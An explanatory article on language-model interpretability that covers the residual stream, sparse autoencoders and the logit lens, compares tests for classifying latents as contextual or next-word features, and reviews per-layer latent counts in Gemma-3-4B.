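# From Context to Next-Word Prediction: What Feature Counts Show Across the Layers of a Language Model

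## Layers, features and how a model predicts the next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer works on the numbers produced by the one below it, and only the top layer's output is used as the prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internals of such networks, can inspect the numbers at any layer. These numbers encode little more than which words the text contains at the bottom of the stack, but have to identify the next word by the top.

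### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257 entries). Assuming each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The dog buried its" has four positions. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones.

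From then on each position has a single vector of length $d$, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream* and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds to the stream twice. Let $x_i^{l}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the two steps in essentially this form:

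$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\left(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\left(m_i^{l}\right)$$

(Both lines leave out a normalisation that rescales the vector before each step.)

The first addition comes from attention. A layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. For position $i$, a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to one. It then applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the stream at position $i$. A head that puts most of its weight on "dog" when it processes "its" therefore brings information about the dog into the fourth position. Attention never moves information to an earlier position, so the vector at "dog" receives nothing from "buried".

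The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the network's *neurons*. In effect, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

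After $L$ layers, the vector at a position is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention output}_i^{l} + \text{feed-forward output}_i^{l}\right)$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, freeing room for other information.

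### One vector with two jobs

To predict the next token, the model uses only the final vector at the last position, here the one at "its". It multiplies this vector by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,x_n^{L}, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

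Suppose the vocabulary held only three words, with logits of 3 for "bone", 1 for "own" and 0 for "head". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Each logit measures how far the final vector points along that word's row. Because the final vector is a sum, every attention head and feed-forward network contributes its own share to each logit.

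The vector at "its" starts as just the embedding of "its". A model with no layers would pass that embedding straight to the unembedding matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, such a model could at best reproduce how often each token follows the current one. After "its", it would probably favour a common successor like "own". To predict "bone", the model must first add information about "dog" and "buried" to the vector, because the unembedding matrix is applied only to this vector. The same $d$ numbers must therefore hold the relevant information from the text so far and then produce the scores for the next token.

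Keeping information about the text in the vector at "its" is also useful because attention at later positions will draw on that vector when the sentence continues. Attention in layer $l$ takes its input from layer $l-1$, so it can use the vector at every depth except the output of the last layer, which goes only to the unembedding. Before that point, the stream can hold both a summary of the text and a guess about the next word. The model can add the guess without removing the summary, so any shift from one to the other is a change in proportion and need not look like one replacing the other.

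### Why features are directions

To find out what a vector represents at a given layer, researchers need to break it into parts that each mean something. Single neurons, the obvious candidates, are mostly unsuitable in language models because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several things that have no evident connection. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less suitable because they have no special status. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, the model would behave identically but have entirely different coordinates.

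A direction in the space survives such a rotation, in the sense that it turns along with everything else. Much of interpretability therefore rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that a property such as "the text concerns animals" corresponds to a direction $\phi$, and that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ gives the strength of property $i$ in the text at hand.

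A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions need only be *nearly* at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can use this extra room. They trained a network to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent in 80 per cent of cases (80 per cent sparsity), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent sparsity it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

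Storing more properties than dimensions in this way is called *superposition*, and it causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. A property at full strength therefore makes each of its two neighbours look about 31 per cent present when both are absent. If properties are rare enough, these false readings seldom coincide with true ones, and a filter that discards weak readings removes most of the interference.

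It remains unclear whether large language models work like this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat both linear representation and superposition as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others. Their counterexamples to linear representation are properties that spread over several interacting subspaces or depend on nonlinear transformations. Their evidence against superposition is a demonstration that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each property its own. The definition of *feature* is also unsettled. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The toy-model study discusses three definitions but does not firmly adopt any of them. Here, a feature is a property that the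 model represents, whether or not anyone has a tool to isolate it.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for isolating features is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

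$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_1,\dots,d_M$, and $M$ is much larger than the length of $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to exactly zero. In the version that matters most here, the JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it does so with a separate threshold $\theta_i > 0$ for each dictionary entry:

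$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices, the biases and the thresholds to keep the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each non-zero entry of $f(x)$. Earlier SAEs instead penalised the sum of the strengths, which reduced the strengths themselves as well as how many were non-zero, and so made the reconstruction worse.

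A *latent* is one entry in the dictionary, with its own direction and threshold. It is *active* on a given vector when its strength is above zero. The *dictionary width*, $M$, is the total number of latents. *L0* is the average number of latents active per token position.

An example small enough to check by hand uses the vector $x = (2,\ 0.1,\ 1)$ and a dictionary of five latents. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, all biases are zero, and every threshold is 0.7. The encoder's raw output for a latent is then the dot product of $x$ with that latent's direction.

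| Latent | Direction | Raw output | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.28 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the decoder returns $2\,d_1 + 1\,d_3 = (2,\ 0,\ 1)$. The squared error is 0.01 and the loss is $0.01 + 2\lambda$. The threshold removes latent 5, whose raw output of 0.52 comes almost entirely from its overlap with latent 3, the kind of interference that superposition produces. If the SAE had only cut off negative values, latents 2 and 5 would have stayed active and the reconstruction would have been $(2,\ -0.316,\ 1.312)$. The squared error would have risen to 0.27 and the loss to $0.27 + 4\lambda$.

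The gradient that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive moves a threshold towards the point where silencing a borderline activation would increase the reconstruction error by as much as it reduces the penalty. "Active" thus has a precise meaning, but it depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ silences some latents that would otherwise have stayed on, even though the language model itself hasn't changed.

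*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of SAEs of this type that Google researchers trained for every layer of Gemma 3, the company's family of openly available models. In the four-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-4B, every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 256,000 latents, in versions with an L0 of 10 and of 100. Four selected layers also have larger dictionaries, of up to about a million latents. Even with the smallest dictionary and the higher L0, fewer than one latent in a hundred is active at any one position. Each single-layer SAE learns its own dictionary, so a shared number does not imply any relation between latents at different layers.

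McDougall and colleagues use "latent" for an entry that an SAE has learned, to distinguish it from the features that the model is thought to contain. The SAE's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but has no term for meaning or next-word prediction. A latent may therefore match a feature closely, cover part of it, or match nothing of interest. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the token "short", even though the feature is present, because a second latent specific to that token has taken over part of the first latent's direction.

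### Reading a layer early

A simpler way to inspect a layer uses only parts that the model already has. All the vectors in the residual stream have the same length, so the unembedding matrix fits any of them. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to the vector after layer $l$, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_i^{\,l} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{l})\right)$$

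Here norm is the normalisation the model applies before its real output. At $l = L$ the formula gives the model's actual prediction, and at a lower layer it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the layers above. This is reasonable to try because each layer adds to the stream, so whatever an early layer contributes towards "bone" stays there unless something cancels it. But a middle layer may also hold information about the next word in directions that the unembedding matrix does not capture and that later layers have not yet converted. The logit lens misses this information, but an SAE at the same layer might detect it.

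Both tools apply to the vector at "its". After the first few layers, this vector should mostly represent the sentence so far, including the dog, the burying and the possessive that needs a noun. After the last layer, it has to favour "bone" as the next word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) counts the latents in Gemma-3-4B that respond consistently just before a particular missing noun, and the count rises steeply from about the middle layers. At what depth does the vector shift from mostly representing the text so far to representing the next word?

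## What makes a feature contextual or predictive

To find the depth of such a shift, researchers have to distinguish features of the text so far from features of the next word. A *contextual feature* carries information about the current and earlier tokens, while a *next-word feature* carries information about the next token or raises the probability of particular next tokens. These definitions overlap. The model computes the vector at "its" entirely from the tokens up to "its", so everything in that vector is information about the text so far. And almost any fact about the text so far shifts the odds of the next word at least a little. Researchers therefore use narrower tests, and different tests can classify the same latent differently.

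A riddle from the Gemma-3-4B study illustrates the differences. Someone thinks that everyone has forgotten their birthday, until people jump out of the dark to make them smile, because "they have planned a ___". The missing word is "surprise", and Chlapanis and colleagues recorded which latents were active at "a".

### Four tests

Besides its decoder direction $d_i$, each latent $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, the row of the encoder matrix that determines when it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each direction with the model's own vocabulary. If $W_E$ is the matrix with one token embedding per row, their two formulas are:

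$$\ell_E^{\,i} = W_E\,e_i, \qquad \ell_U^{\,i} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

The first formula gives an *encoder test* of which tokens activate the latent. If "birthday" scores highly, its embedding points along $e_i$, and the token tends to activate the latent. The second formula gives a *decoder test* of which tokens the latent promotes. It applies the logit lens to one latent's direction instead of the whole vector. Both tests use only the weights, so they need no text. They also skip the layers between the latent and the model's input or output. The encoder test compares a latent from layer 20 directly with the input embeddings, and the decoder test ignores what later layers do with $d_i$.

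A *timing test* finds which upcoming words a latent is active before, and it needs text but no weights. The Gemma-3-4B counts use this test. A latent counts for "surprise" if its median activation just before that word, over up to ten riddles, is above zero. Chlapanis and colleagues justify the test by where the activation is read, since the model turns the vector at "a" into a prediction. But that vector also holds the summary of the text, and a latent belonging to the summary is active at the same moment.

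An *intervention test* changes the latent and measures the effect on the model's output. Liu and Deng remove a latent by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream and then run the remaining layers as usual:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

This is the only one of the four tests that can show that a latent affects the prediction. It cannot confirm the encoder test, because removing a latent's contribution does not show what activated it.

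### Where the encoder and decoder tests separate

Liu and Deng applied both weight-based tests to every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are from the generation before Gemma 3. They called a latent *semantic* if its ten highest-scoring tokens resembled one another in spelling and in their embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on few tokens. They based the cut-offs on the median latent of one reference layer, and the percentages depend on that choice. Under the decoder test, the average share of semantic latents in Gemma-2-2B was about 50 per cent with looser cut-offs and about 10 per cent with stricter ones, although the shape of the curve across layers hardly changed.

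In Llama, the share of latents that pass the encoder test is very high in the lowest layers and negligible after the first third of the layers. The share that pass the decoder test starts near zero and exceeds 50 per cent at the last layer. The two shares cross at layer 11, where fewer than 1 per cent of latents pass either test.

In both Gemma models, the two tests give almost the same curve, high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again in the last. This is because Gemma 2 has *tied embeddings*, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output ($W_E$ and $W_U$ are identical). The encoder and decoder directions of its latents are also similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B. The tests therefore do not reliably distinguish "the current token is 'a'" from "the next token is 'a'", and a latent in layer 2 that only records the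 current token can pass the decoder test. The high share in Gemma's first layers is thus poor evidence of early prediction, especially since Llama, which has separate matrices, has no similar peak there.

To check the decoder test, Liu and Deng removed up to 100 semantic latents at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama. They removed the latents one at a time, each on the text that activated it most strongly, and measured how far the logit of the latent's top-ranked token moved. The median change at a layer ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, against at most 0.13 for non-semantic latents of similar length that were active at the same position. In Gemma-2-9B, the median was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. So the logits of the tokens identified by the decoder test do depend on the latent, most strongly near the top of the model. Liu and Deng recorded the size of each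 change but not its sign, so the experiment doesn't establish that every latent had been raising its token's logit.

Some of the latents that match no tokens affect attention instead. Liu and Deng computed how each latent's decoder direction would shift the attention heads of the next layer. In Gemma-2-9B, about 54 per cent of latents were what they call *query specialists*, meaning that in at least one head the latent would direct over 95 per cent of its attention to just ten other latents. The figure for Llama was about 10 per cent. Removing a query specialist typically disturbed the head's attention around 100 times as much as removing a matched latent. A query specialist at "a" might cause the next layer to fetch information from "birthday". It would then be moving information, a role that neither "contextual" nor "next-word" describes well.

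### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replaced the purely weight-based comparison with two scores that use the running model. Both start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the decoder test ranks highest for a latent. For the *input score*, they took up to 100 sentences in which the latent was strongly active and collected the token in each that activated it most. With $T$ as the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

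$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation by ten times the strongest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then found the token in $\ell$ that ranked highest in the model's prediction. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is

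$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}.$$

In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the list for one latent begins with forms of "hair". The latent promotes "hair" but is active on other words. Its output score of 0.81 means that the intervention gave a token on the list a probability of at least 81 per cent, and its input score of 0 means that none of the tokens that normally activate it were on the list.

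Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the lower half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the top third, the pattern was reversed. Layers in between had low scores on both, much like the middle layers of Llama in Liu and Deng's results. This is the clearest evidence so far for a change from representing the current token to promoting the next one, and the measure includes an intervention.

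The output score can miss a latent's effect on the output, however, because it counts only the tokens on that latent's own list. One latent in layer 8 has a list made up of forms of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly while the model was writing, the model produced "school" over and over. The decoder test had listed "primary" as the token this latent promotes, but the later layers used its direction as a record that the current word was "primary" and predicted what usually follows it. Low output scores in the early layers therefore show only that those latents do not promote the tokens on their lists. The latents may still affect the next word.

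That also helps reconcile the scores with the logit change of 1.4 that Liu and Deng measured at layer 5. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 1.4 multiplies a token's odds by about four. A token that started at one in a million would rise to about four in a million, which is a real effect but barely changes a score based on probability. Liu and Deng also tested only latents with coherent lists, on the texts that suited them best, while Arad and colleagues sampled at random and used one neutral prompt.

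Arad and colleagues developed the scores for *steering*, which means changing activations to push a model's text towards a chosen concept. They counted how many tokens from a latent's list appeared in 20-token continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Later layers account for part of this gain, but within those layers, filtering by output score still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some improvement was to be expected because the output score is also based on the listed tokens.

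AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text on concept, fluency and how well it follows instructions, is a more independent check. Using SAE steering with an output-score filter on Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues scored 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31. Their own run without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter improved the results by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The improvement is roughly threefold when measured against the 0.19 and 0.14 that the AxBench paper reported for SAE steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

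### Sorting the latents at "a"

Four imaginary latents at the end of the birthday riddle show how much the tests' results can differ. The table gives the expected result of each test in a model with tied embeddings, if the latents behave as their labels suggest.

| Latent active at "a" | Encoder test | Decoder test | Timing test | Intervention test (removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last token is "a" | Contextual: matches "a" | Next-word, but wrongly: also matches "a" | Next-word: active before any noun that usually follows "a" | Next-word: the case for a singular noun weakens |
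| The text is about a birthday | Contextual: matches "birthday" | Next-word: matches "birthday", "cake", "party" | Depends on how many riddles for the noun mention birthdays | Small change now, perhaps more in later sentences |
| A noun follows | Contextual: matches "a", "the", "its" | No clear result: thousands of nouns rise slightly | Next-word: active before every noun | Next-word: nouns lose probability to other words |
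| "Surprise" comes next | Contextual, but wrongly: matches "surprise" as an input | Next-word: matches "surprise" | Next-word: active before "surprise" | Next-word: "surprise" loses probability |

Only the "surprise" latent represents a particular upcoming word, which is what most people would mean by a next-word latent. The decoder, timing and intervention tests classify it correctly, but the encoder test misclassifies it because tied embeddings make a word look the same as input and as output. The timing test is the least strict of the four. The last-token latent passes it whenever most riddles for a noun end in "a", and the noun latent counts as informative about "surprise" even though it would be just as active before "table".

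The birthday latent is the hardest to classify because it both summarises the text and makes "party" more likely than "invoice". Under the timing test, whether it counts towards "surprise" depends on the other riddles for that word. If only one of the ten riddles is about a birthday, the median is zero and the latent isn't counted. It would count towards "cake" if nearly all the riddles for that word mentioned birthdays.

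A latent can also be both contextual and predictive without any error in the tests. Arad and colleagues found a few latents with high scores on both measures, although most had one score near zero. One in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B responds to "contact" (input score 0.87) and, when amplified, makes the model write "lenses" (output score 0.22). Another, in layer 3, responds to "have" and promotes "been". In each case, a single direction represents the current word and predicts a word that usually follows it. Something similar could easily happen with meanings in the riddle. A latent for unexpected events might become active when people jump out of the dark, remain active at "a", and raise the probability of "surprise" there. Classifying it as only one kind would be arbitrary, because the content of the text and the next word express the same concept.

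### Latents that perform a function

The noun latent is hard to classify with the decoder test because it promotes no short list of words. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme version of this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They borrow two terms from programming. A *value-like* latent is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* latent is tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, so the word it helps produce depends on the prompt.

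The researchers looked for pointer-like and value-like latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. Pointer-like candidates came from four tasks in which the prompt supplies a pattern to follow. In one, the prompt gives examples of a made-up rule and ends with "Every storpist is a", where the right answer is "stopin". A latent qualified if it was active just before the answer in at least 90 per cent of all examples and consistently across different sets of prompts. Between 4 and 78 latents qualified for each combination of task and SAE. Value-like candidates came from a task about which country a city is in, where a search for latents that control the country selected 2,828 to 12,900. The two groups had no latents in common.

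Removing the pointer-like latents together could sharply reduce accuracy. In a task where pairs of trigger words stand for an answer, removing nine latents from one SAE cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, whereas removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94 per cent on average. Removing five latents from another SAE lowered accuracy on a copying task only to 96 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the controls. These results are for whole groups, so a single latent may still be dispensable.

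Hoang and colleagues removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The removal always subtracts the same direction $d_i$, but the later layers can turn it into a different change at the output each time. Of 239 pointer-like cases, 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for, and 74 of the remaining 80 had effects scattered over many directions. Only three changed the output in one consistent direction. Effects confined to a few directions were more common among value-like latents, at between 14 and 36 per cent of those with enough data, depending on the SAE. But only 25 out of 10,632 value-like latents changed the output in one consistent direction.

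The selection rule makes this result likely for the pointer-like latents, because a latent that is active before hundreds of different answers can hardly promote any one of them. The finding about value-like latents is more surprising and a bigger problem for the decoder test, which assigns every latent one fixed list of promoted tokens. At layer 12 of 26, such a list is at best a rough guide to what the latent will do in a given sentence. Liu and Deng's strong results for token lists are compatible with this, since they tested each latent on one text and followed only its top token. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one model, so it remains unclear how general the finding is.

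### Features that help only later

The birthday latent may be most useful after "surprise". For example, knowing that several people planned the surprise hardly helps to predict the noun, but it matters if the next sentence begins with "They". In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an ideal predictor of the immediate next token could do without it. Such features need explaining because training rewards a model only for predicting next tokens.

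Training works by computing the *gradient* of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would alter the prediction error most, and stepping against it. Let $L_j$ be the error of the prediction made at position $j$, and consider the vector at one position $i$ and one layer. Rofin and colleagues compute each gradient twice, once normally and once with a block that stops it from passing through this vector, written $\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}$. The total gradient then splits exactly into three parts:

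$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{direct learning}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}\right)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

In *direct learning*, an error in predicting "surprise" changes how the model computes the vector at "a". In *pre-caching*, a term Rofin and colleagues take from earlier work on look-ahead, the error comes from a later prediction that used this vector through attention. In *circuit sharing*, the error comes from a prediction that did not use this vector. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learned because it helps elsewhere also runs at "a", whether or not it is useful there.

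Rofin and colleagues tested the account on small models that they could retrain with a route disabled. They prevented pre-caching by blocking gradients between positions, and circuit sharing by using separate parameters for the early and late parts of a sequence. In one task, ten random symbols were followed by ten drawn from whichever symbol had been most frequent. During the random part, the most frequent symbol so far doesn't help predict the next one, but ordinary models represented it anyway. Disabling either route made this symbol harder to recover from the vector, and disabling both made it hardest to recover. Models without pre-caching never learned a second task, which required one layer to mark which tokens came after an "A" so that the next layer could use the information.

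Rofin and colleagues also studied a more complex case, a six-layer model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They recovered the state of each square from the model's vectors. Some discs have no effect on which moves are currently legal, and the model represented these less accurately than the others. The gap widened in deeper layers. They then retraced the training run to estimate how much each part of the gradient had contributed. For discs that did not matter to the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed positively. The evidence comes from one training run and 16 central squares, but it matches the prediction well.

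In small language models trained on children's stories, disabling pre-caching raised the average loss substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29. But parts of speech and grammatical relations remained about as easy to recover, so the models could learn simple syntax directly. Pre-caching clearly mattered for only one feature, a token's position in the story.

Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma-2-2B Rofin and colleagues used an intervention. They removed a latent at position $i$ in layer 15 and measured how much the predictions changed, both for the next token and for later ones. If $D_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions, the ratio of delayed to immediate effect is

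$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}}.$$

A latent with a $Q$ of 3 affects later predictions, taken together, three times as much as the immediate one. Of 16,384 latents, 14,565 had enough effect for the ratio to be worth computing. Their ratios vary continuously, with no natural boundary between latents that mainly affect the next word and those that mainly affect later ones. Very high and very low ratios were more common among latents related to code, mathematics or text structure. In theory, the ratio approximates the balance between pre-caching and direct learning, but only near the end of training, not over the whole of it.

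Rofin and colleagues also trained simple linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the vector at layer 15. Latents with a high $Q$ contributed less to these maps than latents with a low one, so a high $Q$ should not be taken as a sign that a latent encodes particular words in advance. Rofin and colleagues suggest that later words are partly predictable because features useful for predicting the next token also happen to be informative about the tokens after it, which would require no planning. A more immediate problem for the timing test is that a latent whose effects come mostly after "surprise" is still active at "a", and counts as a next-word latent just like one that raises the probability of "surprise" itself.

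## Feature counts by layer in Gemma-3-4B

*The Grounding Gap*, by Chlapanis and colleagues, applies the timing test to every layer of Gemma-3-4B, but the paper is mainly about how language models ground abstract concepts such as justice, that is, how they connect them to sensation, emotion and social life. When 21 models listed properties of such concepts, they relied on word associations more than people do and mentioned emotions and internal states less. No model's answers correlated with human answers at more than about 0.37, while the answers of two groups of people would correlate at over 0.9.

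In a later part of the project, Chlapanis and colleagues asked whether Gemma 3 contains latents for these kinds of meaning, even if its answers make little use of them. They first collected the latents that were repeatedly active when the model was about to produce a noun of a given kind. They studied the instruction-tuned models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and for the smaller one they plotted the number of latents found at each layer. An appendix presents the plot in one figure and interprets it in one paragraph.

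### Nouns and riddles

The 426 nouns fall into four categories: 110 sensorimotor, 102 internal-state, 102 social and 112 abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues chose them by their scores in four published collections of human word ratings. The social nouns, for instance, scored highest for socialness, and the abstract nouns scored low for concreteness. The sensorimotor category combines eleven groups of ten, such as nouns connected with taste, with hearing or with the hands. If a noun qualified for more than one of the sensorimotor, internal-state and social categories, the researchers removed it from each.

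Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote ten sentences for each noun, all ending in that noun. The prompt specified sentences about everyday life that make the last word obvious, "like a very simple and easy riddle to learn the word". It also included a theme, such as "visual perception", for every category except the abstract nouns. A script removed the final noun from each sentence and checked that it was the intended one. Of 4,260 possible sentences, 3,521 remained, an average of 8.3 per noun.

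For the timing test, Chlapanis and colleagues recorded each latent's activation at the last remaining token and took the median over all the sentences for a noun, so that no single sentence would have much influence. They used sentences rather than isolated words because many latents don't activate on a word by itself, which is unlike the text an SAE was trained on. The match is still imperfect, because the riddles are plain sentences and McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models on chat conversations.

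The procedure does not require the model to predict the right noun, so a latent counts towards "surprise" even where the model would have continued "they have planned a" with "party". The riddles are easy enough that Gemma-3-4B probably favours "surprise" in most cases. But this also means the counts describe the model's layers only when the next noun is highly predictable. They could be different where many continuations are plausible, as in most ordinary text.

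### What it takes for a latent to count

Suppose a latent has these activations before "surprise", sorted from low to high:

$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1.2,\ 1.5,\ 2.0,\ 3.1,\ 4.0$$

The median of ten values is the average of the fifth and sixth, here $(0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.6$. This is above zero, so the latent counts. If the 1.2 were a zero, the median would be zero, no matter how strong the other four activations were. A latent therefore has to be active in at least five of ten sentences. With $n$ sentences, the minimum is $n/2$, rounded up, so it is also five for a noun with nine surviving sentences and four for a noun with eight.

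Beyond that point, strength and regularity don't affect the count, so a latent that is weakly active in five riddles out of ten counts as much as one that is strongly active in all ten. The distinction between active and inactive is at least clear, because the JumpReLU threshold sets weak readings to exactly zero.

Chlapanis and colleagues plot two groups of latents:

- A *specific feature* has a non-zero median for at least one of the 426 nouns.
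- A *candidate feature* has a non-zero median for at least five nouns of the same category.

Every candidate feature is also a specific feature, but the term "specific" is looser than it sounds. A latent that is active before all 426 nouns counts as specific. A latent that is active before 16 nouns, four from each category, also counts as specific, although it is not a candidate. A latent for food could become a candidate by being active before only five of the ten taste nouns.

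Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that latents active before only one noun either fired randomly or are very specific to that noun. A latent could enter the count by being active by chance in at least five of ten riddles for any noun. For a latent active at 1 per cent of positions, independently of the text, the probability of this is about 1 in 40 million for a given noun and about 1 in 100,000 for at least one of the 426 nouns. For a latent active at 10 per cent of positions, the ceiling McDougall and colleagues report for their SAEs, the probability for at least one noun is about 50 per cent. But few latents can be so common, because the average latent is active at less than 1 per cent of positions.

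A latent could more easily pass by luck for a noun with very few surviving sentences, but random firing is unlikely to explain most of the count. These latents must be responding to something the riddles for a noun share, which could be the coming noun but could also be the theme, wording or grammar.

### The two curves

The documentation of Google's Gemma software library lists 34 layers for this model. McDougall and colleagues number them from zero, so layer 17 is the eighteenth layer and its output comes 53 per cent of the way through the stack. If Chlapanis and colleagues use the same numbering, their results are as follows:

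| Layer | Depth | Specific features | Specific features per noun, if none is shared | Candidate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 | Up to 44% | Few | – | Low |
| 17 | 53% | About 1,500 | 3.5 | Slightly higher |
| 24 | 74% | About 3,500 | 8.2 | Level |
| 33 (last) | 100% | About 3,500 | 8.2 | Sudden step up |

The number of specific features more than doubles between layers 17 and 24, rising by nearly 300 per layer on average, and then stays constant through the last quarter of the model. This rise is spread over about a fifth of the model's depth. Chlapanis and colleagues treat layer 17 as the start of the rapid increase, but the count there is already over 40 per cent of its final level.

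Each layer has its own dictionary, so the 3,500 latents at layer 24 are not the 1,500 from layer 17 plus 2,000 new ones. A property that the model represents at both layers may correspond to one latent at layer 17 and three at layer 24, or the other way round.

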